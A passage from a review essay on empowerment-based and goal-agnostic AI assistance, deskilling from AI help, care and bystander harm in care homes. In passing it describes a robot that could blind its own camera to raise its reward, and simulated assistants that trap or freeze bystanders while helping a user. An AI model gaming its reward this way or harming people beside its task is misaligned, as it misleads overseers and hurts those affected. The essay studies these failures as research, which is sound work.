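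Reddy and colleagues first calculated the score for about 540,000 moments of use recorded in earlier studies, in which people had typed by eye gaze, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. In four of the five sets of recordings, people tended to do better with interfaces that had higher scores. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean that the interfaces were in the same order whether ranked by score or by people's results.

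One set of Lunar Lander recordings at first showed a strong correlation in the wrong direction. An artificial copilot had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's inputs, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the flight. When the researchers measured influence on the end of the flight, the correlation became positive. They made this change after seeing the real results, and a designer without those results couldn't do the same. They acknowledge that choosing how far ahead to measure influence requires knowing whether the user wants to control what happens next or what happens in the end.

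They then had 12 people move a cursor to targets with a mouse whose direction the computer had rotated by a random angle. The interface tried up to 30 angles, for ten attempts each, searching for a higher score. In less than half an hour, participants reached the targets much faster than with random rotations. For most of them, the interface settled near the normal direction or its exact opposite. The opposite direction gives the user just as much influence, and people can learn to reverse their movements. This is a harmless version of the problem Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe, where a system that gives everyone the wrong outcome still transmits plenty of information.

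In a harder test, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 flights, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The interface had only eight adjustable numbers, and its only user was an expert who had helped design the method.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that the method could eventually help people with total locked-in syndrome, who can't give ordinary feedback. For them, a way to make their signals have an effect might matter more than floor space cleared of obstacles. But the method is demanding to use, because the user has to make up to 300 attempts, many with a bad interface, while still trying to do something purposeful.

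### Writing autonomy into the score

A designer can also score autonomy directly. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* does this for a program that gives emotional support. The program writes several possible replies and chooses the one with the highest utility, subject to a limit on risk:

utility = 1.00 × autonomy support − 1.00 × dependency risk − 1.25 × coercion risk + 0.35 × supportiveness.

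Four small language models estimate the four quantities. The program also receives a description of the user that includes their goals, boundaries and vulnerability, so it avoids guessing the goal only because someone has already supplied it.

The program's average utility was 0.41 on 200 invented conversations. A version trained only to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning) scored 0.16, and a version trained on pairs of better and worse replies (preference optimization) scored 0.34.

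A drop in the average coercion estimate, from 2.05 to 1.89, accounts for 0.20 of the larger improvement of 0.25. The dependency estimate fell only from 2.33 to 2.30 and supportiveness didn't change, which is a modest result for a program whose stated aim is support without dependency.

The test favoured the program, because automated evaluators scored the replies on the same measure that the program used to choose them. One person also compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the program's in 14, which could easily be chance. The researchers also tried 10 real conversations, but only with the version trained to imitate.

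The designers of the formula have to decide in advance what makes a good reply. With these weights, one extra point of supportiveness offsets only 0.28 points of coercion. Suppose a man mentions that he has stopped taking his heart tablets. Telling him firmly to ring his doctor today might sound more coercive than asking how he feels about the tablets. If so, the program would ask the question unless the firm reply scored much better on something else. The designers may have good reasons for that preference, but they chose the weights without knowing his situation.

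Choice counting and human power also depend on the advance judgement that having more within reach is good. That judgement is much less specific, so it leaves more for the person to decide but doesn't help the assistant with the heart tablets. The table compares these objectives with the empowerment methods from earlier sections.

| Objective | What the assistant must know | Does it look past the present moment? | Did real people take part? |
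|---|---|---|---|
| Variance as a stand-in for empowerment | The person's possible actions, and a simulator | Yes, a set number of steps | Yes, 20 players of a computer game |
| Effective empowerment | What the person did and what followed | Yes, with less weight on distant moments | No |
| Predictable code | The program so far | Only to the end of the predictable part | Yes, 18 programmers |
| Choice counting | Which states tend to follow which | Yes, but the larger tests measured choice only one step ahead | No |
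| Human power | A model of the world, the possible goals, and how people would pursue them | Yes | No |
| Option-preserving penalties | What would have been possible otherwise, usually for the robot | Yes | No |
| Signal-based interface | The user's signals, and the situation before and after | As far as the designer chooses | Yes, 12 people with a mouse and one author using gestures |
| Autonomy-preserving dialogue | The conversation, and a description of the user that includes their goals | No, it scores one reply at a time | Only one person, who rated replies |

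## Does more control for the person amount to better care?

Myers and colleagues worry that their assistant might discourage people from having children. Suppose a couple can choose among 16 holiday destinations, and a baby would reduce that to 4. Their control over where they go, measured in bits, would fall from 4 to 2. An assistant that managed their calendar and savings solely to keep that number high would have a reason to make the baby harder to afford.

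Most commitments reduce a person's options. A woman who takes a job with fixed hours or promises to visit her brother every Sunday usually gives up options on purpose. The promise is worth something to her brother because she won't decide afresh each week. Keeping it lowers her effective empowerment. If she goes every Sunday, her choice carries no information, whereas deciding by coin toss would give her 1 bit a week.

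As a defender of empowerment could point out, promises often bring more options later, since a brother who can count on her may look after her when she is ill. But people also keep promises to the dying, who can't return the favour. An assistant that valued promises only for the options they bring would have a reason to discourage her visits once her brother no longer recognised her.

Resting and being looked after also temporarily reduce a person's control. A man with flu may want his daughter to bring him soup, close the curtains and stop asking him questions. Offering him a choice of soups would increase his measured control but probably make him feel worse.

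### What the designer has to decide

The couple's loss of holidays looks so large because the example records only where they go. Suppose the designers also record how the couple spend weekday evenings. They had 2 ways to spend an evening before the baby and have 8 now, most of them involving the baby. If any evening can go with any holiday, the bits can be added together. The couple had 4 + 1 = 5 bits before and have 2 + 3 = 5 bits now, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either life. If the designers recorded holidays by country instead of by town, the assistant might even prefer life with the baby.

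Recording everything wouldn't settle the question. A choice among a thousand nearly identical chair positions counts as almost 10 bits, more than all the couple's holidays and evenings combined. Someone has to decide which differences to record, which is partly a decision about what matters to people.

Choosing the time horizon also involves such a decision, though designers are unlikely to be thinking about things like sleep when they make it. Suppose a tired woman has 1 bit of control at every moment if she stays up. If she goes to bed, she has none for eight hours and 2 bits at every moment after that. If the designers use the objective of Myers and colleagues with one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, everything more than eight hours away receives 0.8 percent of the total weight. Going to bed then scores a weighted average of 0.016 bits and staying up scores 1, so an assistant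 following this objective should keep her awake. With a discount factor of 0.9999, everything after the first eight hours receives 95 percent of the weight, so going to bed scores 1.9 bits and staying up still scores 1.

Designers could protect the couple by giving extra weight to differences that involve a child. The method would still be goal-agnostic, because the weight wouldn't be based on an estimate of what this particular couple wants. But if a couple had decided against children, the assistant would have a reason to steer them towards having one. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because treating all wants as equally likely is also a view about what people want.

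Myers and colleagues also assume that the assistant and the person share the same description of the world. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might earn reward without helping. Suppose a woman always turns towards the bathroom when she is holding her pill box and towards the kitchen when she is holding a cup. If the robot can see her hands, it can predict where she will go, so her turn adds no information. If it points its camera at the ceiling until she has turned, the same turn carries 1 bit of information, which increases the robot's reward even though it has not helped her.

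Goal inference also needs a description of the world and fails when that description leaves out the real goal, so this is not an argument for going back to it. But an assistant that had correctly inferred that the couple were saving for a cot would at least have a reason to help them.

### Carrying or teaching

Suppose the woman who shares her flat with a robot has broken her hip and can't walk by herself. One robot could carry her to whichever of the four rooms she points at. Another could teach her to use a walking frame, without ever carrying her, until she could reach two of the rooms alone. Her empowerment would be:

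| What the robot does | While the robot is there | While the robot is away |
|---|---|---|
| Carries her to any of four rooms | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Has taught her to reach two rooms | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An objective that measures her control only while the robot is there gives carrying the higher score. This follows from the definition of empowerment, not from an experiment. It applies to the method of Myers and colleagues because their formula measures the person's influence while the person and the assistant act together. Unless the designers add periods without the assistant, the score doesn't reflect how she would manage alone.

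A more flexible robot could teach her to walk and still carry her on request. She would then have 2 bits when the robot was there and 1 bit when it wasn't, which is better than either row of the table. But the lessons would not increase this robot's reward, because while it is there she has 2 bits whether or not she can walk. If the lessons take any time away from carrying her, the robot gets more reward by skipping them.

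One possible fix is to remove the robot for part of its training and count her control during those absences too. If it is away for a share q of the time, the robot that only carries her gives her an average of 2(1 − q) bits, while the robot that only teaches gives her 1 bit. Teaching therefore gives her more control on average only when the robot is away more than half the time, which would be unusual for a robot that lives with her.

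The repair gives the flexible robot a reason to teach, but often a weak one. Suppose the lessons take 30 days, during which the robot doesn't carry her and she can't yet go anywhere alone. If the robot is away 1 percent of the time, she loses 1.98 bits a day during the lessons, or 59.4 in total. Afterwards, being able to walk adds an average of 0.01 bits a day. She would need 5,940 days to make up the loss, which is more than 16 years, and she is in her eighties. If the robot is away 10 percent of the time, she would need 540 days.

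So the designers would have to make absences much more common in training than they are in her life, or give them more weight. Either way, they would have to decide how much her independence is worth, as Kleiman-Weiner does when he counts only the days the person spends alone. They would also have to find out how she manages without help. A simulation can include as many falls as the training requires, but nobody should leave a real woman alone with a broken hip to collect data.

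### Independence with help

Many disability-rights advocates would object to the assumption that the woman is independent only when the robot is away. They see independence as deciding how to live and directing the help one needs, even if other people carry out many of the tasks. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair takes two hours to dress by himself and fifteen minutes with an assistant. If he dresses alone, he is too tired to go to work. He would lose his job if a caregiver, trying to make him more independent, made him practise his buttons every morning.

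*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with AI assistants, takes a similar view of lost skills. Someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered in the paper's sense. The loss matters when people needed the skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. The paper also doesn't treat deference as a problem in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let someone else take charge.

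Empowerment partly supports this reply. The woman has 2 bits only because the robot takes her where she points. If it chose the destination itself, her pointing would make no difference and she would have 0 bits, so the measure does include her control over the help she gets. But a second robot would also make up for the first one's absences, without any walking lessons. If each robot is away 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are away only 1 percent of the time, and she has an average of 1.98 bits.

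But the two robots' absences may not be independent. If one company runs both and ends the service, she loses them on the same day. The man in the wheelchair can dismiss an assistant who handles him roughly and hire another, and much of his independence comes from being able to do so. A score that records only which room the woman reaches doesn't include this ability. Designers could add "dismiss the robot" to her list of actions, but dismissing it is a poor option if she then can't get out of bed.

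The reply also doesn't show that carrying is better than teaching. After a broken hip, one woman may badly want to walk to the shops again, while another would rather be carried and save her strength for painting. An assistant could ask each woman which she prefers, but her answer would be information about her goals.

### What happens to people's abilities when the help stops?

People can do better with an assistant while becoming worse at managing without it, so researchers need to measure both kinds of performance. Comparing the two scores isn't enough to show that the assistant caused the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored substantially higher on assignments for which AI was available than in supervised exams without it, but it doesn't attribute the gap to AI because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and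 stakes.

A better test compares people who have lost an assistant with people who never had one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with only their textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The trial lasted four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

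In the trial summarized in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils did better on practice problems with AI. When the researchers took it away, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. Bastani and colleagues think pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch.

Hints from AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho, 2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practise algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, with hints from human tutors or without help. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, and about as much as those given human hints.

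*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with a newer model, GPT-5. Christian also wrote the essay on machine caregiving. Participants worked through 5 to 12 problems, with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and in the fraction experiments the researchers told them their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

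| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after losing AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large effect in the first row is unreliable. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before the assistant appeared. The difference in correct answers shrank to 6 percentage points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping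 was no longer significant.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. These groups had done about equally well beforehand, but participants with the assistant chose how to use it, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

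Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A less worrying explanation for the skipping is that someone who has just watched a machine do fractions, and who is paid the same either way, may see no point in doing three more. The whole session took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over months of use.

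Adults learning a skill for work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the gap as 17 percent. They weren't significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time.

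The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes on the tasks | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check the code and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
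| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers who asked better questions may have been more curious to begin with. Still, the last row suggests that people can hand over a task and also learn from it. Programmers with and without AI differed most on questions about finding errors. Those without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, much as the girl with the shoelaces learns from bows that come undone. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require even less thought from the user, but they didn't test any.

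These experiments mostly concern people who were learning or practising something, whereas the risk for an old woman is that she will lose abilities she has had for decades. Studies of colonoscopy come closer to her situation, because some of the doctors were already experienced when they began using AI. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In an observational study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after doctors started using such software routinely, they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of examinations done without it, down from 28.4 percent before. Sánchez (2026) treats this drop as a signal to investigate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, because a comparison of before and after can't rule out other changes over the same period.

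A newer trial didn't find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Inexperienced doctors found such a growth in 31.9 percent of examinations before the AI period, 39.5 percent during it and 36.3 percent afterwards. The increase from before to after almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent, with no significant change.

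The fall in the 2025 study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues estimate 0.93 for the experienced doctors, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely in their data. However, their measure leaves out the smallest growths, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI period. Taken together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether AI help weakens established skills.

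Such effects are even harder to trace in ordinary life. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that cohorts of people training to an elite level differ in how they practise, in a way consistent with AI use, but says its tests don't establish that AI caused the difference.

People can also hand over their judgement, and the disability-rights reply doesn't defend that kind of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 8 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Some of the most dependent users asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first. Unlike a woman who tells a robot to run the shower, someone who asks whether to shower has handed over the decision, though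 people who are ill or exhausted may have good reason to do so. The study couldn't show how any of these users would have managed without the assistant.

### Enfeeblement and the capacity to care

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell warns of human enfeeblement, in which a whole society comes to depend on machines for more and more of its work and gradually loses the knowledge it needs to maintain its civilisation. People become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thinks preventing this will take cultural as well as technical change, with more value placed on autonomy, agency and ability.

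Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, shares the worry but argues that Russell has misidentified the main loss. People might keep a lot of knowledge and still stop caring about things. By caring, Rousse means being involved in the world in a way that makes some things matter more than others. He considers it a set of skills that people have to practise, and describes four.

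Suppose the woman in the flat notices that her neighbour's curtains have stayed closed all day. *Receptivity*, the ability to be struck by what matters, makes her stop and look. She then has to put her vague unease into words for someone else, which Rousse calls *linguistic articulation*. She knocks on the door without knowing whether the neighbour wants company, which takes *commitment under uncertainty*. She and her daughter then practise *conscientious coordination* by agreeing who will call round on which days and making sure that they both do it.

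A capable assistant could do all of this for her by detecting the closed curtains, drafting a message, recommending the best time to visit and arranging a rota. The neighbour might be better looked after than before, but the woman would have practised none of the four skills. Rousse would prefer assistants that help people do these things themselves, for example by helping someone find words for a concern instead of writing the message.

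The woman wouldn't necessarily care less as a result. She might spend the time she saved sitting with her neighbour. Rousse offers a philosophical argument and no measurements, and the argument holds only if caring fades without practice. The available evidence is only indirect. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the study found evidence that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018 percent of conversations, which it describes as a lower bound. Skipping fractions in a paid experiment is also very different from no longer caring about anything.

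Rousse acknowledges that restoring people's capacity to care wouldn't be enough to make them good. Drug cartels, for example, care about their operations. He says ethical care also requires accountability, reciprocity and respect for other people's autonomy.

If he is right about the risk, measures of control would do little to detect it. A woman with four open doors has 2 bits of empowerment whether or not there is anywhere she wants to go. Her effective empowerment would fall if she stayed in her chair all day, but it would also fall if she began spending every afternoon with her neighbour. It would stay high if she wandered from room to room because she had nothing to do.

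## What happens to other people who share the space?

Care seldom involves only two people. Suppose a robot assists a nurse in a care home, and a linen cart in the corridor blocks her from two of the four rooms on her round. The robot pushes the cart aside, and she can now reach all four, which raises her empowerment from 1 bit to 2. But the cart now blocks the door of a patient who could previously go to any of four places, and the patient's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. If the robot's objective includes only the nurse's control, the robot has no reason to move the cart again.

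Most research on goal-agnostic help leaves the patient out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, for example, model one robot and one human for simplicity. Yang and colleagues added a second person, the *bystander*, in a paper that appeared in November 2025 and was revised in 2026. In their terms, an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment (the control they have given how people actually behave) is lower than it would be with a reference assistant.

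Let E(s) be the bystander's effective empowerment in situation s. If the assistant follows policy π, the bystander's total over time is

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ E(sₜ) ], summed over all moments t from 0 onwards,

where γ is the discount factor and the outer E stands for an average, as before. The bystander's loss is

D = J(reference policy) − J(π),

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero.

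Whether the nurse's robot disempowers the patient depends on the reference it is compared with. Suppose it leaves her with 1 bit of empowerment at every moment. It has disempowered her compared with a robot that does nothing and would have left her with 2 bits, but empowered her compared with a clumsy robot that would have left her with half a bit.

A robot can also disempower someone without doing anything as drastic as blocking a door. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about small trade-offs, which are actions that give the user more control and the bystander less. Suppose each trade-off costs the bystander at least δ. Let η measure how much more the assistant makes such trade-offs than the reference assistant does, with distant occasions counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. Then

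D ≥ ηδ − ε,

so the bystander loses overall whenever ηδ is greater than ε.

Suppose the robot often waits for the nurse outside the patient's door, and the patient loses 0.1 bits each time. If we ignore the discount, she loses 3 bits over 30 extra waits. If she gains at most 2 bits from the robot's other work, such as clearing the corridor at night, she is at least 1 bit worse off.

The theorem is nearly trivial, since losses that exceed gains always leave a net loss. To use it as a forecast, the care home would have to know in advance how often the robot will make these trade-offs. But it does show that the patient's loss from a wait is the same whether the wait saves the nurse two seconds or twenty minutes.

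### Boxes, hallways and a freeze button

Yang and colleagues tested assistants in Disempower-Grid, a collection of small simulated worlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. In one layout they designed by hand, the assistant pushed a box into a narrow hallway and shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way. It could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. The same thing happened with four goal-agnostic objectives, including the variance stand-in of Du and colleagues and two of the choice measures of Franzmeyer and colleagues.

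The researchers then made 110 variations of this layout by moving the goal and a key that people needed to enter it. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals, which suggests that competition for the same goal wasn't the cause.

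Harm was easy to cause in that layout because only one person could pass through its hallway at a time. A broader test compared assistants at four levels of capability on 400 computer-generated five-by-five grids. Two had a body and could move only the boxes next to them, one by pushing and pulling and the other only by pushing. The third had no body and could move any box. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for a few steps. Each assistant either maximised the user's empowerment or tried to get the user to their goal. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

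| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Move boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference did worse for bystanders at every level, so harm to them isn't specific to goal-agnostic help. An assistant that pursues only one person's goal has no reason to leave anything for anyone else, however accurately it infers that goal. More capability didn't always mean more harm. The bodiless assistant that maximised empowerment did less damage than the two with bodies, perhaps partly because it could never physically block anyone.

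Giving the assistant the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate of disempowerment from 58 to 96 percent with goal inference, but lowered it from 31 to 27 percent with empowerment, a fall small enough that it could be chance. One hypothesis is that an assistant pursuing a single destination gains by freezing anyone who might get in the way, and loses nothing if the bystander is standing somewhere the user doesn't need to go, whereas for an assistant that maximises empowerment, every square the user could reach matters, and a frozen bystander blocks one of them. However, in one of the hand-designed layouts, the assistant that maximised empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on.

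### Counting the bystander too

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This largely worked, although Yang and colleagues had expected it to fail. In the 106 variations where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the modified assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward. But the user collected significantly less than with the ordinary assistant, which is a drawback for an assistant meant to help the user.

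Adding up the nurse's and patient's bits gives the result we want for the linen cart. Before the robot moves the cart, the nurse has 1 bit and the patient has 2, for a total of 3. Afterwards, the nurse has 2 and the patient has 0, for a total of 2, so the robot should leave the cart or find somewhere else to put it. But if moving the cart let the nurse reach sixteen rooms rather than four, the total would rise to 4 bits and the robot would shut the patient in. Heitzig and Potham's objective would rule this out because it gives extra weight to whoever has the least power.

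A sum can also count one person's control over another as a benefit. Suppose the patient can spend the afternoon in her room or in the lounge. Whether the patient or the nurse decides, that person has 1 bit of control over where the patient goes and the other has none. The total is the same either way, so the robot would have no reason to prefer that the patient decide. Yang and colleagues avoid this by scoring each person only on where that person ends up. Heitzig and Potham say they haven't yet studied people's ability to influence one another's power.

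Some of this competition may be unavoidable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) simulates two linked pendulums, each with an agent trying to control its own angle. The paper finds states where both agents have a lot of control, but each generally has less than an agent that dominates the other. When the stronger agent works to empower the weaker one, the weaker agent can gain control it couldn't have gained on its own.

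We can't estimate from the grid results how often any of this would happen in a care home. The program that generated layouts started the user in a cramped spot with boxes alongside and left the bystander's route clear, so the user needed help and the bystander had a clear route to lose. A grid of 25 squares also has few ways around an obstacle. The baseline was an assistant that acted at random, which may have blocked people too, so a comparison with no assistant at all might give different rates.

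The simulated people also followed fixed rules, taking the shortest path to their goals, and never complained. A real patient who found a cart against her door would probably call out, and someone would move it. That is less likely to happen if she can't call out, or has stopped trying because nobody came in the past.

### Nurses, residents and families

Care homes have many places where one person getting through can block another. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes narrow, shared corridors containing walkers, wheelchairs and hoists. Evacuation rules limit where a large robot can wait or turn. These rules protect everyone in the building, including people the robot has no information about, and they don't require the robot to calculate anyone's empowerment.

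Fear of a robot can also keep a person from using a passage that the robot's map shows as open. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a participant in a study of caregivers' views expected some patients to be afraid of a moving robotic medication cart. If a patient stays in her room until the cart has gone, she has lost some control, but a robot that only checks whether she could fit past it would not detect that loss.

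It isn't always clear who the bystander is. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that these systems are usually meant to benefit older adults, but staff often operate them and interpret their data. A robot bought for a care home's residents could end up responding mostly to the night staff. People's interests can also conflict. Clinicians may want detailed monitoring data while residents would rather limit what the system records, and staff may welcome automation that saves time while families want more human contact.

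Measures based on where people can go don't capture privacy. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. It identified 118 distinct risks, only seven of them in healthcare and care. One risk was that a shared voice assistant may reveal something sensitive that one user told it when another user asks it a question. If two residents share a room and an assistant, one could learn about the other's diagnosis without any change in where either of them can go.

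Families disagree about monitoring too. For *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree*, Berridge (2019) interviewed 18 women who received Meals on Wheels and 10 of their adult children about location tracking, sensors in the home and web cameras. The children liked each technology more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers understood it and how important it was to involve their mothers fully in the decision. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* suggests that the generations differ because the risks and benefits of monitoring fall differently on each. For example, a camera in a mother's kitchen can relieve her daughter's worry, but the mother is the one being watched.

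*Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of people without siblings who care for their parents from far away, found that many thought their parents' wishes should outweigh other considerations, including health. One participant compared being monitored at home to living in a boarding school. Others saw little need to restrict even sensitive images within the immediate family.

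Professional carers who want more monitoring may have good reasons. In *Misalignments of values and preferences*, a nursing home carer worries that residents who fall and can't call loudly enough for help might lie injured for hours. Some older people would still rather stay independent and let ageing take its course. A robot that counted an alarm as giving the carer more control and the resident less would be right about who gains and who loses, but it would have no way to determine which of them should prevail.

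### Who decides the weights?

Any objective that covers several people has to weigh them against one another. Even adding up everyone's bits does this, by giving each bit the same weight. Heitzig and Potham require the result to depend only on how much power people have, not on who they are, so a nurse and a patient with equal power would count equally.

*Harness-MU* (2026), a design for language-model agents that serve several users in an organisation, weights people by rank. If φ is a number that rises with authority, person k gets the weight

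w(k) = φ(k) / Σ φ(j), summed over everyone j.

Suppose a care home gave nurses a φ of 3 and patients a φ of 1. With one nurse and one patient, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. Moving the linen cart gives the nurse 1 bit and takes 2 from the patient, so its weighted value would be 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, and the robot would shut the patient in. It would not do so if the weights were equal. Rank is a sensible way to decide whose instructions an office assistant should follow, but in a care home it would give the least weight to the patients, whom the home exists to serve.

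Another approach is to find out how much each person wants each outcome and do whatever is best in total. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game in this way to a robot that serves several people. They warn that people may then have a reason to mislead it. Suppose a robot is choosing an activity for two residents:

| | Music | Quiz | Film |
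|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ruth | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Value to Sam | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

If both are honest, the robot runs the quiz. But if Ruth pretends the quiz is worth nothing to her, its total falls to 0.7 and she gets her music. Gibbard's theorem implies that any fixed method of choosing among three or more outcomes leaves some opportunity to gain by this kind of pretence, unless the method lets one person dictate the result.

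A second paper from the same year, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, gets around the theorem by having people act for themselves before the robot helps. They receive the benefits of what they choose, so pretending to have other preferences means giving up things they want. If Ruth had to avoid quizzes for a month to convince the robot that she disliked them, she might decide that the pretence wasn't worth it. The paper proves that honesty is each person's best strategy in its setting. But a resident who can't get out of bed can't demonstrate her preferences this way, so the method works worst for people who need the most help.

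A robot that only measures control doesn't have to ask Ruth about quizzes, but people could still influence it. If it favours whoever has the least power, a resident might get more of its time by seeming less able than she is.

Newer tests measure how well robots and assistants handle conflicts between people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether one agent can follow several users' instructions and keep their information separate. It argues that current systems have no built-in way to distinguish users' roles or resolve conflicts between users. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, a robot fails if it carries out one person's request regardless of its effect on others. To pass, it has to name the people affected or the rule at stake, and then propose a compromise, propose an order for taking turns, or refuse. The robot with the linen cart could tell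 the nurse that the cart would block the patient's door and ask whether to put it by the lift. Asking doesn't settle whose control matters more, but it leaves the decision to a person who can be held responsible for it.

The robot can only name people it counts as affected. *RobotValues* (2026), another household benchmark, counts a person as a stakeholder only if the robot's immediate decision materially affects them. This keeps the scenarios manageable, but a patient who is asleep when the cart arrives may not be affected until she wakes up, so the rule could leave her out.

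Designers could ask everyone involved what matters to them. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) consulted 23 people about a companion robot and treated the values of relatives and other indirectly affected people as equally important. Thirteen of the participants were caregivers or therapists and five were residents. If designers averaged such answers, the staff's views would count more than twice as much as the residents', even though nobody had chosen that weighting.

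*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, lists unsettled questions in the field, including whose interests should come first. In practice, somebody often has to decide that for a particular person. The family members and professionals interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* stressed that older people should choose for themselves whether to use monitoring devices. For people with dementia who can't legally decide, they thought the family or the care team could choose, after explaining the technology's purpose to the person. A daughter who wants a camera in the kitchen might therefore decide whether her mother has to live with it.

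## When may a caregiver refuse, and can it do so without knowing the person?

A daughter who puts a camera in her mother's kitchen against her mother's wishes is overruling her. Carers sometimes have to overrule people, for example when a two-year-old pushes a fork towards an electrical socket, or when a compulsive gambler asks his assistant to move the rent money into his betting account. Another example is a woman with dementia who puts her coat on over her nightdress at two o'clock on a January morning to collect her children from school, though they are in their fifties.

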